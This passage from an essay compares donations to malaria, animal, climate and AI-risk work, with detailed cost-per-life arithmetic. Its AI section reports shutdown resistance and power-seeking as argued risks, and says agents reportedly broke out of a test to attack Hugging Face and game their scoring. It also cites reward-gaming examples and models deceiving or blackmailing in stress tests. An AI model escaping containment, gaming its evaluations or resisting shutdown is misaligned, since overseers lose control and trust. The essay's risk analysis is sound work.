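The donor can test how much the weights matter by changing them. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, on an earlier grant, values preventing the average under-five death at 116 units. Replacing that with the early 2019 value of 48 lowers the Ituri nets from 16 times the benchmark to about 10. Keeping today's value for a life but doubling the value of income also gives about 10, so nets remain well ahead of cash in both cases. Even if she gave no weight to saving lives, the expected gains in later earnings would leave the nets at two to three times the benchmark, only slightly behind cash. But those gains depend on a forecast of what small children will earn decades from now, so someone who cares mainly about income has good reason to prefer cash, which reaches people immediately.

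Cash also lets recipients decide what they need, and it may save lives. GiveDirectly publicised a study in August 2025 in which cash for mothers halved infant deaths. If that result holds widely, cash could come closer to bed nets in cost-effectiveness under GiveWell's moral weights.

### Animals

A gift to an animal charity may help hundreds of animals for the price of saving one person. To earn the top rating from SoGive (2021), a charity analysis group, a charity had to save a human life for at most £5,000, or spare one chicken the suffering of very poor living conditions for at most £5. These are standards, so they don't show what any charity has achieved. At $1.30 to the pound, a charity that just met the standard for chickens would spare about 1,500 of them with $10,000.

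The same money given to Malaria Consortium would avert about 160 DALYs, counting 63 for each of the 2.5 deaths averted. If the animal charity spares each of 1,500 laying hens a year of suffering, it does more good as long as a year of a hen's suffering matters more than about a tenth as much as a year of healthy human life. If it instead helps 1,500 chickens raised for meat, which live only about six weeks, a year of their suffering would have to matter more than about nine-tenths as much. A campaign that reached ten times as many birds per dollar would lower both thresholds tenfold.

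Trials can't determine how much weight to give an animal's suffering relative to a human's. A donor who thinks that chickens feel little, or that their suffering hardly counts, will choose a malaria charity almost regardless of cost. Someone who gives a hen's pain even a modest weight may choose an animal charity instead, and 80,000 Hours ranks factory farming above global health.

### What the estimates leave out

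GiveWell counts the survival of the people a programme protects and their later earnings, but not what else they go on to do or how their survival affects their country's growth and politics. The earnings are hard to predict, since advanced AI may change the economy before the children a programme protects are old enough to work. It is also uncertain whether saving lives increases the population, because parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Whether a larger population is good in itself is a moral question, and a donor who cares about animals would also have to consider the meat that more people would eat.

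Some of the omissions are mistakes. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), a follow-up to an internal search for errors, lists a failure to account for people who were already getting the same help from other sources. Correcting this lowers the estimated number of people who get help only because of the programme.

These figures also describe some of the best health charities that GiveWell has found, and a typical charity probably does far less. Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice* tells donors that a top charity can multiply their impact a hundredfold. That is a fundraising claim, but the site also cites a 2020 paper in which Caviola and colleagues found that people vastly underestimate how much charities differ in effectiveness. Most charities have no estimate as detailed as the one for Ituri, so the donor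 can't say how many lives her $1,000 for the hospice would save, or whether lives saved is the right measure of its work.

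## What climate giving and personal environmental action achieve

Climate charities measure their results in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) kept out of the air, and count other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. To reduce emissions, the donor could emit less herself, buy offsets, give to groups that work on policy and technology, or campaign in her free time. The cost per tonne differs by a factor of a thousand or more between these options, and the cheapest reductions are the hardest to verify.

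### Emitting less

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) puts an average American's lifetime emissions at 1,276 tonnes, or about 16 tonnes a year. *The climate mitigation gap* (Wynes and Nicholas, 2017) estimates that in rich countries, living without a car saves about 2.4 tonnes a year, skipping one return flight across the Atlantic saves 1.6, and eating only plants saves 0.8. Making all three changes would save 4.8 tonnes a year, nearly a third of the American average.

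The evidence for these figures is good, because burning a litre of fuel releases a known amount of CO2. It is less certain how much one person's choices change total emissions. Where a government caps total emissions, as the European Union does for flights within Europe, an airline that burns less fuel can sell its spare permits to another polluter, which can then emit more. However, friends may copy the donor's habits, which would reduce emissions further.

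If a charity can avert a tonne for $10, a gift of $48 does as much as a year of all three changes. At $100 a tonne, the gift would have to be $480. So someone who would find the changes hard can do more for the climate by giving, unless the charity spends a great deal to avert each tonne. But going without a car also saves money, so some people don't have to choose between the changes and giving.

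### Offsets and removal

Many carbon credits sell for less than $10 a tonne, but most don't represent a full tonne. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined studies of more than 2,000 projects and concluded that less than 16% of the credits issued represented real reductions. At that rate, a $7 credit costs about $44 per tonne actually averted. Direct air capture, in which machines take CO2 out of the air so that it can be stored underground, is much easier to check but costs hundreds of dollars a tonne.

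After keeping her $300 promise, the donor has $700 of her reserved $1,000 left for this year's 16 tonnes. That would buy 100 credits at $7 each, just enough to cover her emissions if 16% of the credits represented real reductions. Removing 16 tonnes by direct air capture would cost thousands of dollars. She keeps the budget at $700 and spreads it across several kinds of project, since any one of them may achieve nothing.

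Offsets are a way for a donor to make up for her own emissions, but a poor use of the rest of her money. Giving to policy and technology work can be about ten times as effective as the best direct projects, according to *Top climate nonprofits*, a guide from Giving Green, which recommends climate charities.

### How advocacy could avert a tonne for a dollar

Governments and companies spend about 200 times as much on climate as philanthropists do, so a small group that improves that spending can have a large effect. The standard example is Germany's early solar subsidies. They were a very expensive way to cut emissions at the time, but Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), who advise donors at the charity Founders Pledge, think more than 95% of the benefit from cheaper panels will fall outside Germany.

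An analyst can estimate the cost per tonne of lobbying for a new law by multiplying the tonnes of emissions the law would avert by how much the group raises its chance of passing, then dividing the group's budget by the result. Suppose a law would avert 100 million tonnes and a group spends $1 million promoting it. If the group raises the chance of passing by one percentage point, it averts a million tonnes in expectation, at $1 each. If it raises the chance by a tenth of a point, each tonne costs $10, and at a hundredth of a point, $100. Nobody can detect even a one-point change in the chance of passing from the outcome of a single law.

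Most published estimates are near the cheap end. Stein (2026) writes in *New Research* that Giving Green, which he runs, uses about $1 a tonne as a rough benchmark for its grants. In 2018, Founders Pledge modelled the future work of the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group, at $0.29 a tonne, with an optimistic figure of $0.03 and a pessimistic one of $5.50. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* quotes Johannes Ackva, who manages the fund, as saying that the 2018 analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions".

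Ackva and his colleagues explain why the uncertainty is so large. The chance that no one else would have funded the group could be 20% or 60%, a threefold range. The advocacy's effect on policy, the policy's effect at home and its influence on the rest of the world are each uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Multiplying 3 × 10 × 10 × 10 gives a factor of 3,000.

That factor is the ratio between the result if every step goes as well as it could and the result if every step goes as badly as it could. If the steps are independent, as Ackva and colleagues assume, they will seldom all go that well or that badly at once. If each range is treated as the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of the combined result spans a factor of about 60. The individual ranges may well be wider than tenfold, which would widen the total. Even a factor of 60 would mean a range as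 wide as $1 to $60 a tonne.

Founders Pledge responds by comparing climate groups with one another. Two groups that both promote new technology depend on many of the same unknowns, such as how often advocacy succeeds, so an analyst can often tell which is better without knowing what either achieves per dollar. This is a sensible way to run a climate fund, but it doesn't help a donor choose between climate and malaria, because the unknowns about climate advocacy don't cancel out in a comparison with bednets.

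Climate advocacy can also raise emissions. Founders Pledge credited the Clean Air Task Force with averting CO2 at $0.11 a tonne through its work on an American tax credit for capturing and burying carbon. But a commenter on *Climate recommendations in EA* argued that the group's support for that tax credit probably raises emissions.

### What changed in American politics

In July 2025, the US Congress repealed most of the tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars, while the Trump administration cut staff at the Department of Energy and cancelled its projects. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about half of American climate policy and funding has been lost, and attributes part of the damage to climate donors. Donors had given left-leaning groups at least ten times as much as conservative ones, so the movement had few conservative allies when Republicans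 took power. Large environmental groups had also opposed faster infrastructure permits because they might help some fossil fuel projects, although most of the projects awaiting approval were for clean energy.

Founders Pledge now advises donors to protect the institutions that support clean energy rather than back another neglected technology, a shift it began in late 2023. It also favours goals such as faster permits, which politicians can support without caring about the climate, and advises donors to spread their money across countries that are unlikely to turn against climate action at the same time. According to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), the fund granted $38.8 million that year, more than half of all it had ever given. It put $22.8 million into American conservative groups through DEPLOY/US, and expanded its work in Europe and on replacing coal in Asia. Giving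 Green has shifted too. In its priorities for 2026, it stresses that emissions are moving towards poorer countries and calls American federal policy "in flux" (Giving Green, 2026).

One of the 2025 grants shows how hard it is to measure the results. Founders Pledge gave DEPLOY/US $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups defending a federal office that lends to new energy projects. Congress kept the office, and Founders Pledge counts this as a success. But Trump's energy secretary had praised the office as lean and efficient, so it might have survived without the grant. The grant was probably a bargain if it saved the office, but it may have averted no emissions.

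### Giving time to a campaign

Estimates for campaigning cover donated money, not volunteered hours. Giving Green modelled donations to climate activists in the United States and estimated a cost of $0.15 per tonne of emissions avoided in its realistic scenario. Its estimates ranged from $0.07 per tonne avoided to a case where every $1.04 spent added a tonne. Giving Green considers harm highly unlikely, but the fight over permits is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

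The donor can volunteer two hours a week, or 104 hours a year. If a campaign would otherwise pay someone $20 an hour for the same work, her time is worth about $2,100 a year to it. At $100 a tonne, that averts 21 tonnes a year, over four times as much as the three lifestyle changes together, and at $1 a tonne it averts 2,100. These figures hold only if the campaign needs her work. She would add little to a group that already has enough people to hand out leaflets, but her time might be worth more than $20 an hour to a group that lacks an accountant, if she can do the accounts.

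### From tonnes to deaths

To compare this with malaria work, the donor needs to know how many deaths a tonne of CO2 causes. Bressler added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. For each year up to 2100, he calculated how much an extra tonne emitted in 2020 would raise the temperature and how many more people would die as a result. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes.

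That estimate assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, which now looks too pessimistic. Each extra fraction of a degree kills more people when the world is already hotter, so a tonne of CO2 does less harm if total warming is lower. With 2.4°C of warming, which is within the 2–3°C that 80,000 Hours considers likely, Bressler's model gives one death for every 9,318 tonnes.

| Cost per tonne | Averted by $8,000 | Cost per death averted at 4.1°C | Cost per death averted at 2.4°C |
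|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8,000 tonnes | $4,400 | $9,300 |
| $10 | 800 tonnes | $44,000 | $93,000 |
| $100 | 80 tonnes | $440,000 | $930,000 |

GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. To match them on deaths alone, a climate group has to avert a tonne of emissions for about $0.80 to $1.25 in the hotter world, or about $0.40 to $0.60 in the cooler one. Some published estimates for advocacy are that low, but every offset and removal project costs far more per tonne.

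The range around Bressler's central figure is wide. At the high end, emitting only about 1,500 tonnes causes one death. At the low end, extra warming saves lives, because milder winters prevent more deaths than hot summers cause. The economist David Friedman has criticised a later set of estimates for ignoring that richer people can better protect themselves against heat. According to a comment on *New Research*, correcting for this and for the uneven pattern of warming would cut the part of the damage due to heat and cold from $90 a tonne to between $17 and $37.

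The newest comparison is less favourable to climate than the top row of the table. Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions*, a research brief from 2026, counts deaths from both heat and fossil-fuel air pollution. It assumes that good climate funds avert a tonne for $0.50 to $3.50, and estimates a median cost of about $10,000 per life saved. At a typical cost of $2 a tonne, this implies very roughly one death for every 5,000 tonnes. The brief compares the $10,000 with $1,600 to $2,550 for the best health programmes, figures it derives from a large funder's targets. The $10,000 is only about two to three times GiveWell's current cost per life saved.

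The lives saved by cutting emissions also lie mostly far in the future. In Bressler's model, a million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 5 deaths between 2046 and 2050 but 40 between 2096 and 2100. And heat mainly kills old people, who lose far fewer years of life than a small child who dies of malaria. Grilo (2024), in *Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's*, allows for this by counting in DALYs. He estimates that averting about 100 tonnes saves one DALY. At $1 a tonne, that is about $100 per DALY, almost exactly his estimate for GiveWell's top charities. His title is more optimistic because he used the old figure of $0.29 a tonne.

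### What deaths leave out

Bressler's count covers only deaths from heat and cold, and only until 2100. It omits deaths from infectious disease, hunger, floods and war, as well as the lives that cleaner air would save. A count of deaths also leaves out people who lose their homes or farms, and species that die out. Such omissions could be large or small, so someone has to estimate them. *Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* is therefore wrong to conclude from such gaps that climate work is probably at least ten times as cost-effective as the best alternatives.

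Economists try to put a dollar value on all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes, which they call the social cost of carbon. Rethink Priorities started from a standard estimate of $195, which includes heat deaths, rising seas, energy costs and lost crops. It then added air pollution, gave every life the same value and gave more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than to a dollar lost by a rich one. These changes raised the estimate to about $1,600 a tonne. If a climate fund averts a tonne for $2, each dollar does about $800 of good.

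Coefficient Giving, which values lives and incomes in a similar way, aimed for $2,000 of good per dollar from its health grants when Rethink Priorities made the comparison. According to Stein, it has since lowered the target to $1,000 because it expects other donors to give more. Rethink Priorities adds 25% for tipping points, such as the release of more greenhouse gas from thawing permafrost, which brings its estimate for climate giving up to the new target. If warming also slows economic growth year after year, rather than causing one loss at a time, the estimate rises to $2,000–$5,000.

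Ackva disputed this result in the comments on Stein's article. The standard estimate relies on projections in which the world still emits nearly 20 billion tonnes a year in 2100 and keeps emitting heavily into the 23rd century. Ackva finds this implausible for a world much richer than ours, and thinks it makes the estimated cost of carbon at least five times too high. Dividing $800 by five gives $160, far below what Coefficient Giving expects from health. His criticism carries some weight because he runs a climate fund and would gain from the higher number. Stein, who runs Giving Green and sits on Rethink Priorities' board, would also gain from it.

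Stein agreed that the projections were too pessimistic but doubted that they mattered so much. He had also heard that Coefficient Giving's staff estimated the cost at about $700 a tonne, ignoring damage after roughly 2100 and effects on growth. If that unpublished figure is right, distant damage accounts for a little over half of Rethink Priorities' $1,600, and Ackva's correction is too large. Climate giving would then do about 70% as much good as Coefficient Giving's target at $1 a tonne, and about 35% at $2.

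The higher figures, which include slower economic growth, are harder to defend as a comparison. A commenter on *New Research* noted that healthier and better-educated children may also speed up growth. A researcher on the Rethink Priorities study agreed that the team had mostly examined the climate side, but knew of no strong evidence on whether health programmes raise or lower growth. Until someone estimates the growth effects of both in the same way, this adjustment is not a sound basis for the donor's choice.

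### Climate change as an existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at about 1 in 1,000. He could find no clear way for climate change to kill everyone, since even 20°C of warming would leave many coasts and highlands cool enough to live in, but he allowed for unforeseen effects. He put the same risk from AI at 1 in 10.

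In *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead, a researcher who has also worked at Founders Pledge, built several models of how warming might directly cause human extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. In a passage that Stein quotes, Halstead still calls climate change one of the world's most important problems. But he thinks the next dollar would do more good if spent on AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war, because they are so neglected.

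*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues, argues for more concern but doesn't give a probability. It argues that scientists have studied warming above 3°C too little for anyone to be confident that it is safe, and that the danger lies less in heat itself than in failures that cause other failures. For example, a drought could cause a food crisis that starts a war between nuclear-armed states. Models of direct extinction, like Halstead's, would miss most of that danger. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied later that year that climate researchers already focus too much on implausibly high emissions. Both criticisms can be right, because moderate emissions could still cause extreme warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected, and a fragile society could collapse under moderate warming.

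Newer work hasn't settled the question, but it doesn't point to a large risk of extinction. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate* (2025), the geographer Mike Hulme describes the danger as real but "not existential". Unstable ice sheets, ocean currents and similar systems could cause deaths by 2100, and Rethink Priorities expects those deaths to justify tens of millions of dollars of research, a small sum compared with what global health needs.

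Ord's 1 in 1,000 would matter little to a donor who counts only people alive today. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If humanity emits another 2,000 billion tonnes, about 50 years' worth at the current rate, and the risk grows in proportion, there is one expected death for every 250,000 tonnes. That adds less than 2% to Bressler's figure for the hotter world. A 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would add nearly a fifth. The risk of extinction adds much more for someone who also counts all the people who might have lived later, but Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times higher.

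### The Gates memo

Bill Gates brought the choice between climate and health to a wide audience in October 2025, with a memo to delegates at the upcoming UN climate conference in Brazil. *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025) argued that climate change is serious but won't end civilisation, and that governments shouldn't cut health and development funding to pay for climate action. ThePrint reported that Gates thought a "doomsday outlook" had led the climate community to focus too much on near-term emission goals. He wanted to judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives, and saw health and prosperity as the best protection against a warmer world.

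Several climate scientists objected. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton said that Gates had set up a false choice between climate action and aid for the poor, and that opponents of climate policy would misuse his words. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said that Gates had it backwards and that no threat to developing countries is greater than the climate crisis. Hulme agreed with the memo and said he had made similar arguments for years.

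Oppenheimer's objection is strongest where the money for climate action would come from a carbon tax or electricity bills, since cutting that spending wouldn't pay for vaccines. It is weaker where a government pays for both climate action and vaccines from one aid budget, as several do, and there the cost per life saved supports Gates's view. Mann may be right about the size of the threat, but a dollar spent on cutting emissions can remove only a tiny part of it, and most of the benefit comes decades later, while a child in Ituri needs a bednet this year.

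Gates's memo is a weaker argument against giving to clean-energy policy. He wants more work on technologies that make clean energy as cheap as fossil fuels, which is much of what Founders Pledge and Giving Green support. Seven months before the memo, his organisation Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme, which had been the largest funder of advocacy for energy innovation. Founders Pledge spent $3.5 million to keep some of the programme's former staff at work.

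## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how far money lowers the risk

A gift to AGI-risk work saves lives only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can observe that effect directly. Donors have to estimate it by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe, the share of that probability that further work could remove, and the fraction of that share that a given budget would remove. They also need to know the effect of an additional dollar, which is usually smaller than the average effect per dollar.

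Two estimates of how far $1 billion would lower the risk can differ by a factor of 100 without either relying on absurd numbers. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and $20 billion of further work could remove a fifth of it. That would lower the risk by one percentage point, or an average of 0.05 points per $1 billion. Now suppose the probability is 1%, and $100 billion of further work could remove only a twentieth of it. Each $1 billion would then lower the risk by an average of 0.0005 points.

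These falls in percentage points are absolute risk reductions. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth lowers it by one point, while cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.01 points. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours expects, the effect of each extra dollar falls quickly as spending grows. Raising spending from $10 billion to $11 billion would then do about a seventh as much as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion.

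### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 replied, and the group analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

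One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A donor who trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean, because expected deaths depend on the average probability.

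The median had been 5% a year earlier, but the doubling overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round already gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

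The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question with dates attached. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

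| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine the two rows, a reader would need the probability of each kind of progress. According to a correction quoted under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. That 23% has circulated as a figure for rapid progress, but it isn't the probability that rapid progress will happen.

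The 10% figure appears in both surveys, but for different outcomes. The institute's question covers disasters that most of humanity would survive. AI Impacts' question covers only more severe outcomes, but these include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Several people who work on AI give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He gave that figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't a representative sample.

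The surveys also have weaknesses. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 10%, so it would overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. It probably also under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues it sampled from. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, partly on the ground that few people who start the survey drop out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Portfolio mentions another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern and only 3% named existential risk. That result can be consistent with the AI Impacts findings, since someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

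Nobody has a record of predicting such events, and building AI systems doesn't teach anyone how often civilisations collapse. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, but also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Agreement on the number isn't much evidence either, because people can repeat polls they have read. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was exactly 10%, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating published polls.

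### The argument about power

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI might cause human extinction. First, people could use it to make weapons such as engineered viruses, or cause a disaster with it by accident. Second, an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The argument for the second danger usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that a system is more likely to reach its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on and has more resources. Systems with very different goals might therefore all resist shutdown and seek power.

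In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows the probabilities of an invented sceptic who doubts only the third and fourth premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 65% |
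| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 10% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power over people on a large scale | 65% | 20% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 0.4% |

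Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The sceptic's doubts about two premises lower the original estimate by a factor of 13, but that still leaves a risk of about 1 in 250.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) attacks those two premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but says this doesn't tell us how far an agent will go to get it. Money would help him with most of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks none of the leading arguments shows that this is likely.

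One of those arguments starts from failures in training. Researchers rewarded a simple system for having few unwatered tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A far more capable system might satisfy its instructions in an equally perverse and much more dangerous way. Thorstad replies that these examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

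Another argument uses a mathematical model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, in which an agent can shut down or carry on towards several other outcomes. If the values it places on the outcomes are shuffled among them in every possible way, most of the shuffled versions favour carrying on, because more outcomes lie beyond carrying on than beyond shutting down. Thorstad objects that an agent follows the values it has, and that training doesn't set values at random. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 isn't close to becoming a robber just because swapping the numbers would turn that person into one. Nor does that person become any more dangerous when blackmail and murder are added to the options, even though most of the shuffled versions would then favour crime.

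Thorstad also imagines adding a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By Turner's way of counting, most agents would enter these states, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever agent would avoid them, the number of outcomes isn't a good guide to what it will do.

Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has proved the danger, but that doesn't show the danger is tiny. He argues against the claim that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* unsafe systems do. A model's answer to a moral question also doesn't show how it will act when a task rewards cheating. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test in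 July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. The attack shows that capable agents can work together to break through safeguards, but it doesn't show that they want lasting power or could keep it against people trying to stop them.

Some routes to catastrophe don't depend on an AI seeking power. The misuse that Swoboda and colleagues describe needs only a malicious person with a capable system. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit on the risks of AI, worries that people will voluntarily hand over power as they automate the economy and warfare, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Thorstad's argument is a reason to choose a lower probability than the surveys give, but not a probability near zero. A donor can reasonably try anything from 0.1% to 10% and see whether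 her choice changes.

### How much of the risk work could remove

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much experts think precautions would help. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They thought that 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current practice continued. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. The reductions could still be small, because a risk drops off the list even if it only falls from 11% to 9%. Governments and companies would also carry out most of the measures, so a donor could take credit only for the part of the reduction that her money caused. The survey's threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction.

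Extra safety research matters most if making AI safe is difficult but achievable. If it is easy, companies will probably manage it without charity, because they don't want their products to run out of control. If it is nearly impossible, no realistic budget will solve it, and only a halt to development would help. A high probability of catastrophe therefore doesn't by itself make research a good use of money, and someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone may have less reason to fund it than someone who puts the risk at 5%.

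Governments might adopt AI safety rules even without a campaign for them, so a campaign's effect is only to make the rules earlier, stricter or more likely. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

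### The break-even for people alive now

It is easier to calculate how much a gift must lower the risk to match the best alternative than to estimate how much it will. Suppose the alternative averts one death for every C dollars, and N people are alive. Lowering the probability that everyone dies by p saves p × N lives in expectation. To match the alternative, each dollar must save 1/C of a life, so it must lower that probability by 1/(C × N).

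GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion spent on malaria would save about 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive. To save as many lives in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.0024 percentage points, or 1 in 41,000. That is a reduction of 1 in 41 trillion per dollar.

The required reduction doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is, but the share of the risk that the money must remove does.

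| Probability that everyone dies | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.4% (the sceptic's total) | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.024% |

Lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth up to $410 billion, even without counting future people. The first example at the start of this section beats the bar by a factor of 20, while the second reaches a fifth of it.

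The calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the required reduction in risk is ten times larger, at 0.024 percentage points for each $1 billion. That is 0.24% of the 10% risk that the institute's experts gave for rapid progress, or 1.2% of the 2% they gave for slow progress. If half the risk in AI Impacts' question is of people losing power but staying alive, and a project reduces both halves equally, it has to lower the combined risk by 0.0049 points for each $1 billion. For a donor who cares about losing freedom as well as life, the required reduction is between 0.0024 and 0.0049 points.

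### Years of life in place of lives

A malaria charity mostly saves small children, who have about 63 years left to live, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age, who have about 42 years left on average. If we count years of life instead of lives, spending on AI risk therefore has to reduce the risk by about 50% more to match the charity, or roughly 0.0037 percentage points for each $1 billion.

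The bar also depends on when the catastrophe happens. If it comes in 20 years, many people alive now will have died of other causes, and the rest will be 20 years older. The loss is then about 25 years of life for each person alive today, which raises the bar to about 0.006 points. A donor who expects the danger far in the future and counts only people alive now should therefore discount it heavily. For a catastrophe that happened today, switching to GiveWell's own moral weights, which give an adult's death more weight than a count of years would, raises the bar by only about a third.

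### Why nobody can measure whether a project meets the bar

To test a billion-dollar programme as doctors test a drug, researchers would have to give it to some copies of the world and not others, then count the catastrophes in each group. If the risk were 10% and the programme lowered it by 0.0024 percentage points, they would need about 2.4 billion worlds in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. We have only one world, and if it survived we would learn almost nothing about the programme, because the world would most likely have survived anyway.

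Surveys of researchers can't show how far a programme lowers the risk. Researchers give answers like 5% or 10%, and the programme's effect would be thousands of times smaller than the difference between those two. Any change in their answers in a second survey after the programme would reflect news and mood.

At $150,000 a year per researcher, $1 billion pays for about 6,700 years of research. If the risk is 10%, that research would have to remove only about one part in 4,100 of it to do as much good as bednets. Some people feel that good work must surely achieve this, and their intuition deserves some weight, but it assumes that the work helps. Suppose the programme has a 25% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and otherwise does nothing. The expected reduction is 0.0025 points, just enough to match bednets. If the programme also has a 5% chance of *raising* the risk by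 0.01 points, the expected reduction falls to 0.002 points and it does less good than bednets. A small chance of harm can therefore change which option does more good, and nobody can measure that chance either.

### Research, policy and advocacy

For technical research to prevent harm, it first has to produce a result that other teams can reproduce. A company then has to use that result on a powerful system that would otherwise have caused harm. Nobody can observe whether the system would have caused harm, which is the step that matters, so funders have to judge projects by the earlier steps. Financial Express describes how Anthropic's researchers have found models acting deceptively in stress tests and resorting to blackmail in simulations. Such findings warn people, but they lower the risk only if someone changes a model or a decision because of them.

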